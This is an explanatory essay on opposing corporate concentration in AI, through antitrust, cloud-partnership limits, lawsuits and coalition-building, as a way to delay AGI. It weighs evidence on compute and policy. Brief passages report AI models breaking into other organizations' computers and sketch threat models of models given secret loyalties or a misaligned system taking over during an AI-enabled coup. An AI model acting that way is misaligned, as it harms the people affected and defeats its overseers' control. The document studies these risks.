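# Opposing Corporate Concentration in AI as a Way to Slow Progress Toward AGI

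## The proposal and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Some people who fear that AGI could cause human extinction want to delay it, and one proposal is to do so indirectly, by backing campaigns that already have public support. The main candidate is the campaign against market concentration, meaning the control of AI by a few large companies. Its main legal tool is antitrust law, which prohibits monopolization, anticompetitive mergers and agreements between competitors.

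Someone who fears AGI might write to a competition authority, asking it to undo a merger of two AI laboratories. They would argue that the merged company can use its market power to raise prices, hoard scarce researchers and shut out smaller rivals. They would not mention extinction, although it is their reason for writing. If the authority agrees, one laboratory loses a rich parent company and has less to spend on computing, which the writer hopes will delay its reaching dangerous capabilities. Hillebrandt (2024), in *Should we break up Google DeepMind?*, made a similar request to regulators, and readers disagreed over whether its purpose was to slow AI.

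### Why some people want delay

The case for delay is mostly about timing. It takes time to align AI systems, which means getting them to reliably do what their developers intend, and to check that this has worked. If capabilities improve faster than that work does, developers will at some point be running systems they cannot control. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Both remarks appear in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Hubinger's number is a personal judgment with no track record to test it against, though he works on the problem professionally. *More than 1,200 AI workers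 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports a milder request from a much larger group. In July those employees asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown ever became necessary, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

Four years earlier, people worried about extinction from AI rarely discussed slowing it at all. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, complained that they had dismissed the option almost without argument, while taking on technical projects of enormous difficulty with enthusiasm. Others were coming to the same view, and the essay is a convenient marker for the point at which slowing became a serious option in this community. Grace counts three things as slowing down dangerous AI:

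- less AI progress in general, as would happen if funding for the field fell
- a shift of effort from riskier work to other work, as would happen if worry about very large models sent people and money elsewhere
- a halt to some categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe

The letter about the merger aims to reduce progress in general through its financial effects. Grace's list of means includes persuading funders, organizing worried researchers and restricting the supply of computing power, but not antitrust. One of Grace's arguments still applies well to it. A regulator has to understand a particular technology to speed it up, but needs much less understanding to slow down a broad area of activity, and Grace thinks that ignorant regulation does this unintentionally every day. If that is right, a competition authority could delay AGI without having any opinion about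 it.

Grace also denies that restraint would be a radical departure. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with little else in common have mostly avoided human cloning, without any explicit agreement. These cases support the claim that societies hold back valuable technologies, but they are weaker evidence about a technology on which several of the world's richest companies have staked their future.

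### The main doubts about slowing

One doubt is that if the leading developer pauses, those behind it will keep going and catch up, helped by better algorithms that let them do more with fewer chips. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calculates how long this might take. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) The calculation uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power required for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need a little over three halvings, or about 27 months, to catch up with a paused leader. A developer with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. At the two ends of the confidence interval, the tenfold gap would close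 in about 17 months or nearly four years. Carlsmith adds that algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause, since fewer people would be experimenting and they would have less computing power, but that AI systems that do research could have the opposite effect.

Grace answers that a couple of years would be worth having, because safety research continues in the meantime, governments change, and public opinion can move fast, as it did in February 2020.

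Another doubt is that slowing AI could create an "overhang" of accumulated computing power. If a rule stops companies from training larger models while factories go on making chips, developers can use all that computing power at once when the rule lapses, and capabilities may jump further and more suddenly than they would have at a steady pace. Grace grants that faster progress now might be smoother and therefore safer, but knows of no decisive analysis either way. The risk depends on how progress is slowed. Reducing spending on chips leaves a smaller stockpile than banning training does, which is one argument for limiting funding.

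Then there is China. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, in remarks that Axios quoted. Grace tests this reasoning with a simple game. Two players each choose whether to build powerful AI. Building costs one unit. If only one player builds, that player takes ten units from the other, unless the AI destroys everything, in which case both lose ten. Set the chance of destruction at 50 percent if anyone builds, and one player's expected payoffs are these:

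| | The other player holds back | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

In Grace's game, the best choice is to do whatever the other player does, so believing that the rival will race can be enough to cause a race. The game becomes a true arms race, in which building is better whatever the rival does, only when the chance of destruction is low enough. Grace says the numbers are invented, and the game assumes that both players see the danger. Carlsmith points out that a government that does not believe in the risk will rush ahead regardless, and would not want a mutual slowdown even if offered one.

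Carlsmith also asks how much delay would be worthwhile if the world could coordinate perfectly. Delay postpones whatever safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could do against disease and other dangers. Carlsmith puts each person's ordinary risk of death at about 0.75 percent a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this would be easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades.

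Real coordination is far from perfect, and Carlsmith supports restraint with reservations. Democracies might give up a lead to authoritarian states. International enforcement might also push AI development into a single project or under a single dominant power, which is a problem for anyone who opposes concentration in order to slow AI. Carlsmith still concludes that restraint deserves serious effort, and is more hopeful about rules within one country than about treaties between rivals.

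Someone can accept all of this and still think antitrust is a poor way to delay AGI. The dispute over corporate concentration takes the wish for delay as given and is about whether antitrust would achieve it and whether it is right to use antitrust for that purpose.

### How companies pay for frontier development

A handful of companies do frontier development, which means building the most capable models of the day. In late 2026 the leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Their largest expense is compute, meaning specialized chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity to run them. Developers use compute to train a model and then to answer each customer's question.

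Most of the data centers belong to a few very large companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year before (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). With SpaceX added, the total for the year could reach $828 billion, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) calculated from the companies' own figures in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Some of that goes to things other than AI. In the third quarter, all of these companies except Microsoft spent more on capital investments than their operations brought in.

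Google DeepMind and Meta's researchers can draw on a parent company's profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent and rely on cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, according to the newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*. Anthropic's arrangements are public because it filed a prospectus in October 2026, before a planned sale of shares. Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic. They and Microsoft also sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A cloud company can therefore invest in a laboratory, get part of the money back as rent for chips, take a cut when it resells the laboratory's models, and book a gain when the laboratory's value rises. Antimonopoly campaigners object to this kind of tie, and someone who wants to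 delay AGI may see cutting it as a way to limit a laboratory's money and computing power.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least two thirds of this went to training, research and internal use, so reducing Anthropic's compute would affect the research that worries people as well as its service to customers. Anthropic also told investors that demand for its models exceeds the computing power it has, which suggests that it could not easily make up for losing a supplier.

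Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue over the same six months, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and the share sale could raise up to $100 billion. It therefore needs its cloud investors' cash less than it once did, even if it needs their data centers as much as ever. It has also committed to buying computing capacity for years ahead. The prospectus redacts the total, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report of at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 percent of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. MarketWatch's higher figure of $807 billion is not directly comparable because it includes potential spending on different terms.

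### What antitrust can do

In the United States, the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission can try to stop a merger by arguing in court that it may substantially lessen competition. The law also covers the purchase of part of a company's stock, so it can apply to a cloud company's stake in an AI laboratory. The agencies can challenge a deal years after it closed, and the letter-writer is asking for such a challenge.

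A court can also break up a company that has unlawfully monopolized a market, by ordering it to sell a division. Size alone is not illegal under American law, so the government must prove both that the company has monopoly power and that it used improper means to get or keep it. A court can instead order the company to deal with its rivals on fair terms, for instance by licensing patents, sharing data or giving them access to a service. Such an order could both help and hinder an effort to slow AI progress, because it may weaken the leading company while strengthening its rivals.

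Finally, antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit competition, including by producing less. Under a pacing agreement, AI developers would jointly limit how fast they advance. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that this could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. This is why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver when he called for such an agreement in September 2026 (Miller 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

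In each of these proceedings, the authority has to show harm to competition. Danger to humanity does not count, so the letter-writer argues about prices and shut-out rivals. For the same reason, an authority that takes the case will try to bring about lower prices, more output and faster innovation, even though the letter-writer wants innovation, at least, to slow down.

### Three kinds of advocacy

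People who discuss this strategy often run together three things that the letter-writer might be doing. All three could produce the same letter.

The writer may not care about market power at all. One test is whether the writer would still object to the merger if AGI turned out to be harmless. If not, the argument about competition is a pretext, even if every fact in it is correct.

Or the writer may sincerely think the merger is bad for customers and smaller companies, and would think so even in a world without AGI, but would not have spent a month on the letter for that reason. The concern is then real but secondary. Both this and the pretext are instrumental advocacy, which means pressing a concern mainly because success would serve a different goal, but a writer with a secondary concern believes what the letter says. Leahy and Gabe describe a similar case in a post on the Effective Altruism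 Forum. They kept meeting people who would like AGI progress to stop but think that impossible, and who therefore argue in public only for what seems feasible. These people avoid outright lies, but they choose their words tactically and leave out what they care about most.

The writer may also leave the letter to someone else. Antimonopoly groups oppose concentrated corporate power for its own sake, and a person who fears AGI can give them money, research or technical advice and tell them exactly why. Neither side has to pretend, since each argues for what it believes. The difficulty comes later, when their goals diverge. For example, if the authority undoes the merger and the two laboratories, now rivals, both speed up, the antimonopoly group has achieved its goal but its ally is worse off than before.

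## The case for fighting concentration in order to slow AI

The case takes for granted that delay is worth having, and adds four claims:

1. Progress at the frontier depends on very large spending by a few companies.
2. Antitrust and related campaigns can cut that spending or postpone it.
3. These campaigns have laws, agencies and voters behind them that warnings of extinction lack.
4. A modest amount of extra money or work makes the campaigns noticeably more likely to succeed.

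If all four claims are true, supporting the campaigns delays AGI at low cost. Each is an empirical claim that evidence could overturn, and each has to hold for the industry as a whole. Taking $10 billion away from one laboratory doesn't delay AGI if a rival spends the same money on the same research.

Supporters compare the strategy to a fight over a coal plant. An environmental group opposes the plant because of its carbon emissions, while the neighbors are suing because it would spoil their view. Moving the plant would satisfy the neighbors but not the group. Still, the lawsuits delay the plant and cost the company money, other sites are hard to find, and the company may abandon the project, so the group would be foolish not to help.

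### How much progress depends on spending

Annual capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, has roughly tripled in two years, and most of it is for AI, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026).

The best quantitative support for the claim that such spending drives capabilities comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). It measures capabilities by time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete with 50 percent reliability. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially. In the paper's model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which improves faster when researchers have more compute for experiments. The model implies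 that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of research compute, so halving research compute's growth rate would halve the time horizon's.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. Under those projections, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay for 80 percent reliability would be seven years. They tested the model by comparing different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose developers used nearly the same methods for every size. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² = 0.91 across 30 data points), though they do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

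A campaign would have to hold down the growth of compute for years to cause delays like these. Losing compute once causes a much shorter delay. If a developer's compute doubles every six months, and it loses half once but then grows at the same rate as before, it stays six months behind where it would have been.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute, not research labor, limits the improvement of algorithms. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models such a loop, starting when AI can automate coding and ending when it surpasses top human experts in every scientific field. For a given amount of compute, research is ten times as fast at the end as at the start. The pace also rises with the square root of research compute, so halving the compute slows research by about 29 percent. At full speed, the transition takes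 about 18 months. On the same numbers, a developer with half as much research compute throughout would need about 22 months. Spending cuts would thus cause much more delay before AI takes over research than afterwards.

Better algorithms can partly replace compute, but the evidence is mixed on how much algorithmic progress itself depends on compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Researchers could have developed half of them with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, so Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits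 grow with scale: the adoption of the transformer architecture and a better balance between model size and training data. These findings are compatible, since an idea can take little compute to discover but still need an enormous training run to be of much use. If so, cutting spending would reduce what developers gain from discoveries more than it would prevent them.

### Separating a laboratory from its parent

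When Google merged its two AI teams, DeepMind and Google Brain, in April 2023, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised that the combined team, "backed by the computational resources of Google, will significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (quoted in Colbourn, 2023, *Merger of DeepMind and Google Brain*). If combining the teams under Google speeds up research, separating them from Google should slow it down. An independent DeepMind would have to pay for the chips that Google now supplies and persuade outside investors that each large training run was worth the cost. Some investors would refuse or take longer to decide.

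Hillebrandt asked regulators to review that merger and Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. No authority in the United States, the European Union or Britain examined the DeepMind purchase, because merger rules often apply only above a revenue threshold, and AI startups can be worth a great deal while earning little. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered large technology companies to hand over information about unreported acquisitions from 2010 to 2019. Hillebrandt wanted British regulators to do the same urgently, since they might be able to look back only ten years.

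The 2023 merger took place within one company, but Hillebrandt argues that it reduced competition for researchers and computing resources, and that regulators can examine it whatever the corporate structure. The post cites a precedent, the British order that made Facebook sell Giphy, a library of animated images. Facebook had recently bought Giphy, so the case is better evidence that regulators can undo a purchase than that they can split up teams that have shared an owner for years.

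Hillebrandt offers five grounds for scrutiny:

- market dominance, shown by Google's lead over all universities in high-quality AI publications
- tax avoidance, including Google's waiver of $1.5 billion of DeepMind's debt
- the public interest, because DeepMind's work improves YouTube's recommendations and may thereby polarize voters
- harm to consumers, including DeepMind's handling of the health records of 1.6 million British patients
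- national security, under a British law that reaches back only to 2020

Only the first is plainly about competition. Tax avoidance and polarization may be serious, but they would not normally justify undoing a merger.

The post suggests that regulators consider a break-up but does not propose one outright. It cites economists at Imperial College London who name Google DeepMind as a company that could be "unmerged". It also discusses whether ordering Google to change its conduct, or capping its monopoly profits, might work better because Google could keep developing new technology. Someone who only wanted to delay AI would have no reason to prefer a remedy that allowed this.

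Hillebrandt made the link to slowing AI in a reply to readers, suggesting that the approach "might be more elegant than Pausing AI". A pause reduces consumer surplus, the value that customers get from a product beyond what they pay for it, whereas breaking up a monopoly is supposed to increase it. The appeal is that one policy could both delay AGI and leave customers better off, but these effects conflict, because customers gain from competition partly through faster improvement. Both could occur if a break-up disrupted research at first and sped it up only later. That would suit someone who expects AGI within a few years, but not someone who expects it in twenty. Hillebrandt was unsure whether the net effect would raise or lower the risk from AI, and some readers objected that a break-up would intensify racing among AI companies.

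Separating an AI laboratory from its parent company would not by itself deprive it of resources, since Anthropic has grown without a parent. Campaigners who want to limit a laboratory's resources also have to look at its ties to cloud companies.

### Blocking partnerships with cloud companies

If an authority treated a cloud company's investment in a laboratory as a merger, it could forbid the deal or attach conditions. The laboratory would then have to find other investors and suppliers, probably on worse terms. Even the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an American advocacy group that opposes such intervention, predicts in *Global Regulators Want To Hamstring AI Innovation* that blocking big technology companies' investments would slow the industry, because startups need outside capital. It adds that established laboratories such as OpenAI would benefit because they would face fewer challengers.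 If so, the delay would fall mainly on companies behind the frontier, where it matters least to someone worried about AGI.

Authorities have found it hard to use this power. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the technology industry's power, describes two British cases. In September 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority closed its inquiry into Amazon's investment in Anthropic because the deal did not meet the basic threshold for merger control. It did not decide whether Amazon had gained "material influence" over Anthropic. It also let Microsoft's deal with the French laboratory Mistral stand because it thought the two were still distinct companies. In the United States, the FTC (2025) published a staff report on partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers, which can support a later case but does not itself block any investment.

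The effect also depends on what an authority forbids. An order that barred Anthropic's cloud partners from owning its shares but let them keep renting it chips would leave the more important part of the relationship in place.

### Frightening investors and occupying managers

A campaign can also raise an AI company's cost of capital without winning a case. Investors who think a court might break up the company, bar it from using its training data or award large damages against it will demand a higher return on its shares and data centers, and projects that were barely worth funding will no longer be built.

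*Legal assistance for victims of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes using lawsuits to slow AI. A charity would support people harmed by AI in cases likely to set precedents, much as the Electronic Frontier Foundation does for internet freedom. Besides helping the victims, the suits would "scare away investors" and make AI companies less attractive to work for. The proposal relied partly on a European directive on AI liability, which the European Commission has since withdrawn. *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed?* suggests paying for artists' lawsuits against OpenAI, as the investor Peter Thiel secretly paid for the suits that bankrupted the publisher Gawker. If the artists won, developers would have to license their training data and would have less of it.

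The post on legal assistance also describes scaring new companies out of the market as a desired effect. That might slow AI, but it would leave the market more concentrated. Google can bear lawsuits that raise everyone's costs more easily than a startup can, so an antimonopoly group might reasonably refuse to support them.

Investors were already uneasy in late 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports a November survey of fund managers in which 52 percent expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16 percent wanted companies to spend more. If the build-out depends on weak investor confidence, a serious legal threat might do disproportionate damage.

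Investors' power depends on how much of their money the companies need. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Their operations brought in $542.9 billion, enough to cover about 97 percent of that spending. In the most recent quarter that PYMNTS reviewed, the figure was about 86 percent. These companies are becoming more dependent on outside money, but they could still build most of their current projects without it. Oracle and the independent laboratories depend on it more.

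Legal proceedings also take up executives' time. In October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, marketing and privacy, and reportedly planned to seek testimony from their top executives. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Executives preparing testimony have less time to negotiate chip contracts or plan the next model, and they may postpone decisions that would look bad in court. The subpoenas and the lawsuit were about consumer protection, but an antitrust case would place similar demands on executives.

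This is probably the weakest way to cause delay. Large companies have legal departments to keep such disputes away from their researchers, and they go on building data centers in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that the compute that accumulates during a stop lets a laboratory make up part of the lost time afterwards. If a project would take 18 months and the laboratory's research capacity doubles every year, a complete stop for the first six months would delay the end by only a little over two months. Distracting a chief executive would slow research far less than a complete stop.

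### Building a constituency

Even a campaign that delays nothing directly might build public support for later limits on frontier development. People who have fought an AI company over its market power or its data center have learned to organize, have met other opponents and have less reason to trust the industry, so they may be ready to support a cap on training runs when someone proposes one. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for people working on AI safety to get what they want. Weakening the companies would help too. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Monopolies Are Coming. Now's the Time to Stop Them*, a concentrated industry could more easily block or shape regulation.

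Remmelt (2025) argues in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* that an economic crash would be the best opportunity to restrict AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year at the time and faced cheap competitors. If investors gave up on them, their executives would be distracted and short of money, journalists would turn hostile, and the public would be angry about the waste. Opponents could then secure restrictions that the companies would defeat in good times.

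Remmelt thinks people worried about AGI could not lead such an effort themselves, because talk of extremely powerful AI would sound ridiculous after a crash. Lasting reform would also need agreement among groups that often oppose one another, and perhaps civil disobedience, and the AI safety community has little experience with either. Remmelt therefore wants the community to fund other people's resistance. *Remmelt's Quick takes* (2024) had listed possible recipients, including Foxglove, a legal nonprofit that challenges big technology companies, and the Concept Art Association, which lobbies against the scraping of artists' work. Elsewhere in the series of posts *Preparing for an AI Market Crash* (2025), Remmelt recommends giving the money without conditions, because these groups already suspect AI safety funders of trying to steer them.

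A reader, Karthik Tadepalli, replied that the US government would probably prop the companies up, if only because of competition with China. Remmelt disagreed, but offered to reconsider if the government gave support on the scale of the $280 billion CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chipmaking. So far the companies have not needed rescuing. One post in the series was about preparing for a crash in 2025, which did not come. Remmelt also expected the bubble to burst by 2027, which is still possible given the fall in technology shares in late 2026. The plan does not depend on when a crash happens, but money given to keep groups ready for one is largely wasted if it never comes.

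Others want to join an existing fight. As opposition to data centers spread in 2026, one person proposed supporting it in exchange for a say in its demands. For example, someone whose relative was a county commissioner drafting a data center ban might ask for a clause that forbids companies to release untested models in the county. The county probably lacks the authority to do this, but companies would have to contest the clause, and residents would start asking what an untested model was. A ballot measure with a similar clause could put the idea before many voters even if it failed. The proposer did not think a moratorium on data centers was good policy, but was willing to accept parts of one to strengthen the opposition to AI.

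Critics answered that a local ban only moves the data center, possibly to a place where the campaigners have no influence. One reader of *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool*, which proposes using residents' opposition to nearby construction against data centers, pointed out that AI companies can also pay more for the sites that remain. Karpf, in *The Data Center Bankshot*, calls these local fights an "imperfect vessel" for a much broader backlash, and would not put data centers' energy use among the ten most important concerns about AI. If many protesters share this view, they may be easier to recruit for other limits than their slogans suggest. If most care only about electricity bills and noise, a developer can satisfy them by paying for its own power and building somewhere else.

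### Laws, voters and cost

Antimonopoly laws already exist, agencies employ lawyers to enforce them, and the public has seen governments break up large companies before, so campaigners do not have to persuade a legislature that AI could kill everyone. *Breaking Up the Giants of Harm* (Shaxson and Godfrey, 2024) was already calling for break-ups on behalf of the Balanced Economy Project, an antimonopoly group. Someone who fears AGI can support an organization like this without starting one.

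Warnings about AI itself have become more popular since Hillebrandt wrote. By October 2026, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep it under human control, according to a poll reported in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC issued the subpoenas after AI models broke into other organizations' computers. People who want AI slowed for safety reasons now have public support and an agency that is asking about safety. But there is still no law against endangering humanity, so the FTC had to treat the incidents as possible violations of consumer protection law. The political advantage of arguing about concentration instead of safety has therefore weakened more than the legal advantage.

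Campaigns cost little compared with what the industry they oppose spends. PauseAI, which campaigns directly for a pause, had three staff and planned to spend $440,000 in a year, according to *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a fundraising post. In late 2026, five large technology companies were spending that much on property and equipment about every 15 seconds. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, another appeal for donations, supporters call PauseAI's work one of the best uses of money for reducing AI risk.

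A small budget is good value only if it changes what happens. Antitrust agencies choose their own cases, and a donation may pay for a complaint that they would have received anyway or would never have acted on. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that campaigns against data centers have had mixed results and that well-financed projects at an advanced stage tend to overcome them. If campaigns mostly stop projects that would have failed anyway, funding them will cause little delay, however much is spent.

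## The view that concentrated corporate power is itself the danger

The strategy described so far treats the fight against market concentration as a means of slowing progress toward AGI. Some people think the fight needs no further purpose. In their view, the unchecked power of AI companies causes both the harms people suffer now and the risk of extinction, so anyone who fears either has the same reason to oppose it. Someone who believed this could honestly write to a competition authority about a merger, whether or not they mentioned extinction.

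### One cause for present and future harms

Deogin (2023) made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in *We are fighting a shared battle*. Deogin is the username of Gideon Futerman, who came to AI from solar geoengineering, which aims to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. The essay addressed people in AI ethics, who worked on harms such as biased decisions and unsafe products, and people in AI safety, who worked on loss of control and extinction. The two groups were often hostile to each other, and Deogin wanted them to act together in politics even if they went on disagreeing about the science.

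Deogin argues that AI harms people only after developers build a system and someone deploys it. If companies stopped building these systems and people stopped deploying them, the harms, large or small, would stop too. A handful of companies make the important choices, and everyone else bears the risk without having agreed to it. Deogin therefore traces the problem to the companies' power to make these decisions without oversight.

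Deogin also argues that the remedy is the same whether today's AI is weak or close to superintelligence. If it is a "stochastic parrot", critics' term for a model that recombines text without understanding it, then companies are using the promise of AGI to gain money and influence while selling unreliable systems. Even an unreliable system could cause a catastrophe if a military connected it to its nuclear weapons. If superintelligence is close, then research toward it is a gamble with everyone's life.

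Deogin argues that rules on deployment alone would fail for both weak and superintelligent AI. Research on weak AI gives companies the money and prestige to push dangerous products through despite the rules, and a superintelligent system may be dangerous as soon as it exists. Deogin therefore wants to slow or stop research toward AGI, reduce the hype about it and subject the companies to much more public scrutiny. The suggested tools include competition law, copyright suits, liability for harmful outputs and controls on compute.

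One reader objected that the size of the harm does matter. If AI is weak, its harms are smaller, and its benefits may well outweigh them. Wind farms harm wildlife, but that does not make them bad overall. Deogin replied that the essay was only for people who already thought the current path too risky. This is a large concession, because someone who thinks AI is weak and somewhat harmful could reasonably want strict rules for products and no limits on research. The argument may unite people who already oppose the companies, but it gives others little reason to join them.

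Deogin cites solar geoengineering as evidence that such a coalition could win, because much smaller and poorer groups had held back that technology for at least a decade. In 2021, for example, the Swedish Space Corporation canceled a balloon flight that Harvard researchers had planned over northern Sweden only to test equipment, after the Saami Council and environmental groups objected. But these opponents faced a university research group with no product to sell, whereas AI companies have far more money and more to lose.

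Another reader pointed out that the United States and China consider AI a core national interest, while governments had not seen the blocked technologies that way. Deogin answered that large general-purpose models might have little military value, and that only private companies seemed able to build the most dangerous systems in the near term. In 2026 the US Treasury secretary insisted that America cannot pause because China won't, which fits the reader's view better than Deogin's.

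### Concentrated power as a long-term risk

Deogin asked people who feared extinction to see corporate power as its cause. By 2025, some people concerned with humanity's long-term future were treating extreme concentration of power as a possible catastrophe in itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warn that almost all global power could end up with one country, one company or even one person. In *Introducing AI Futures*, an OpenAI team working on how free societies should adapt to AI calls concentration of power the largest category of risk in the long run.

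*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), a guide for the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, explains how AI could concentrate power in a small group and ranks this among the world's most pressing problems. Large undertakings have always needed many people, and their leaders have had to persuade those people that the work was at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. With enough capable AI systems, a small group could do as much without persuading anyone. The first company to automate AI research might also pull far ahead of its rivals, because each generation of AI would help build the next.

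Hadshar describes several ways to turn AI capability into political power. A head of state could have military AI trained to obey them instead of the law. Executives could give their company's models a secret loyalty, which might spread to systems used by the government and the army. Governments that drew most of their revenue from AI companies would have less reason to look after their citizens. People who relied on AI for advice might get answers slanted in favor of the company that made it. Any of this could be hard to reverse, because strikes and uprisings would have little effect if machines did the work and the fighting.

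Hadshar calls some of these routes speculative, and all of them go far beyond the market concentration that antitrust deals with. No company today earns as much as 1 percent of the world's income. Market share may also be a poor warning sign, because a company that kept its best system to itself would have no sales of it for a competition authority to measure. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies using their most advanced systems internally could acquire intelligence and cyberwarfare capabilities like those of a state, without a state's democratic checks.

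Concentrated corporate power would be dangerous even if humans kept control of AI. Solving alignment might even increase the danger, since a would-be dictator could then trust AI systems to obey. But concentrated power and loss of control can also reinforce each other. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that people who used AI to seize a country would have to give it a great deal of power while struggling to supervise it, which would make it easy for a misaligned system to take over.

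A plan reported in Axios' *First look* (2026) would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one. It recommends a deal among the major powers, with a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Its supporters expect the extra time to reduce the dangers of concentrated power and of losing control of AI. Preventing concentration is therefore one purpose of the slowdown, rather than a means of achieving it as in the original strategy.

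Most of Hadshar's suggestions would not directly slow AI development. They include stronger protection for whistleblowers, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and access to the best AI for legislatures and outside auditors. Hadshar also suggests building data centers in democracies other than the United States so that more countries can run AI, which would spread power but also add compute. Hadshar does not claim that reducing concentration always makes AI safer. A sole developer would have no competitors pushing it to skimp on safety, and Hadshar leaves open whether concentration would raise or lower the other risks on balance.

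### What antimonopoly campaigners ask for

Antimonopoly campaigners have their own reasons for opposing concentrated power in AI, and most of these have nothing to do with AGI.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) sets out a detailed legal program. It divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When someone asks ChatGPT for a joke, the application uses an OpenAI model, which runs in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made. A few entrenched companies control the layers beneath the applications, although the constant arrival of new applications makes the industry look competitive. These companies can overcharge, favor their own products, copy their customers' ideas and make it hard to switch to a rival. Narechania and Sitaraman also worry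 that concentration will worsen inequality, give a few firms too much political influence and leave critical infrastructure dependent on a single supplier.

They prefer rules set in advance to antitrust suits brought afterwards, and borrow them from the law that governs railroads, utilities and other networks:

- structural separation, which keeps a company out of markets where it could use its control of one layer against its own customers
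- open access, which makes it serve all customers on equal terms, sometimes at regulated prices
- interoperability, which makes different companies' systems work together
- public options, in which the government offers a service of its own alongside private ones

They want more competition and less inequality, and do not list slower AI among their aims. They expect regulation to encourage innovation in applications, and think the current market structure may be holding innovation back. The speed of AI comes up mainly as an objection to regulation. They reply that the industry's basic structure is fairly stable even though the technology changes quickly, and that waiting would give the companies time to entrench themselves. Someone who wants delay might like the separation of cloud and model companies, but would have to consider how equal access to chips would help a laboratory's rivals.

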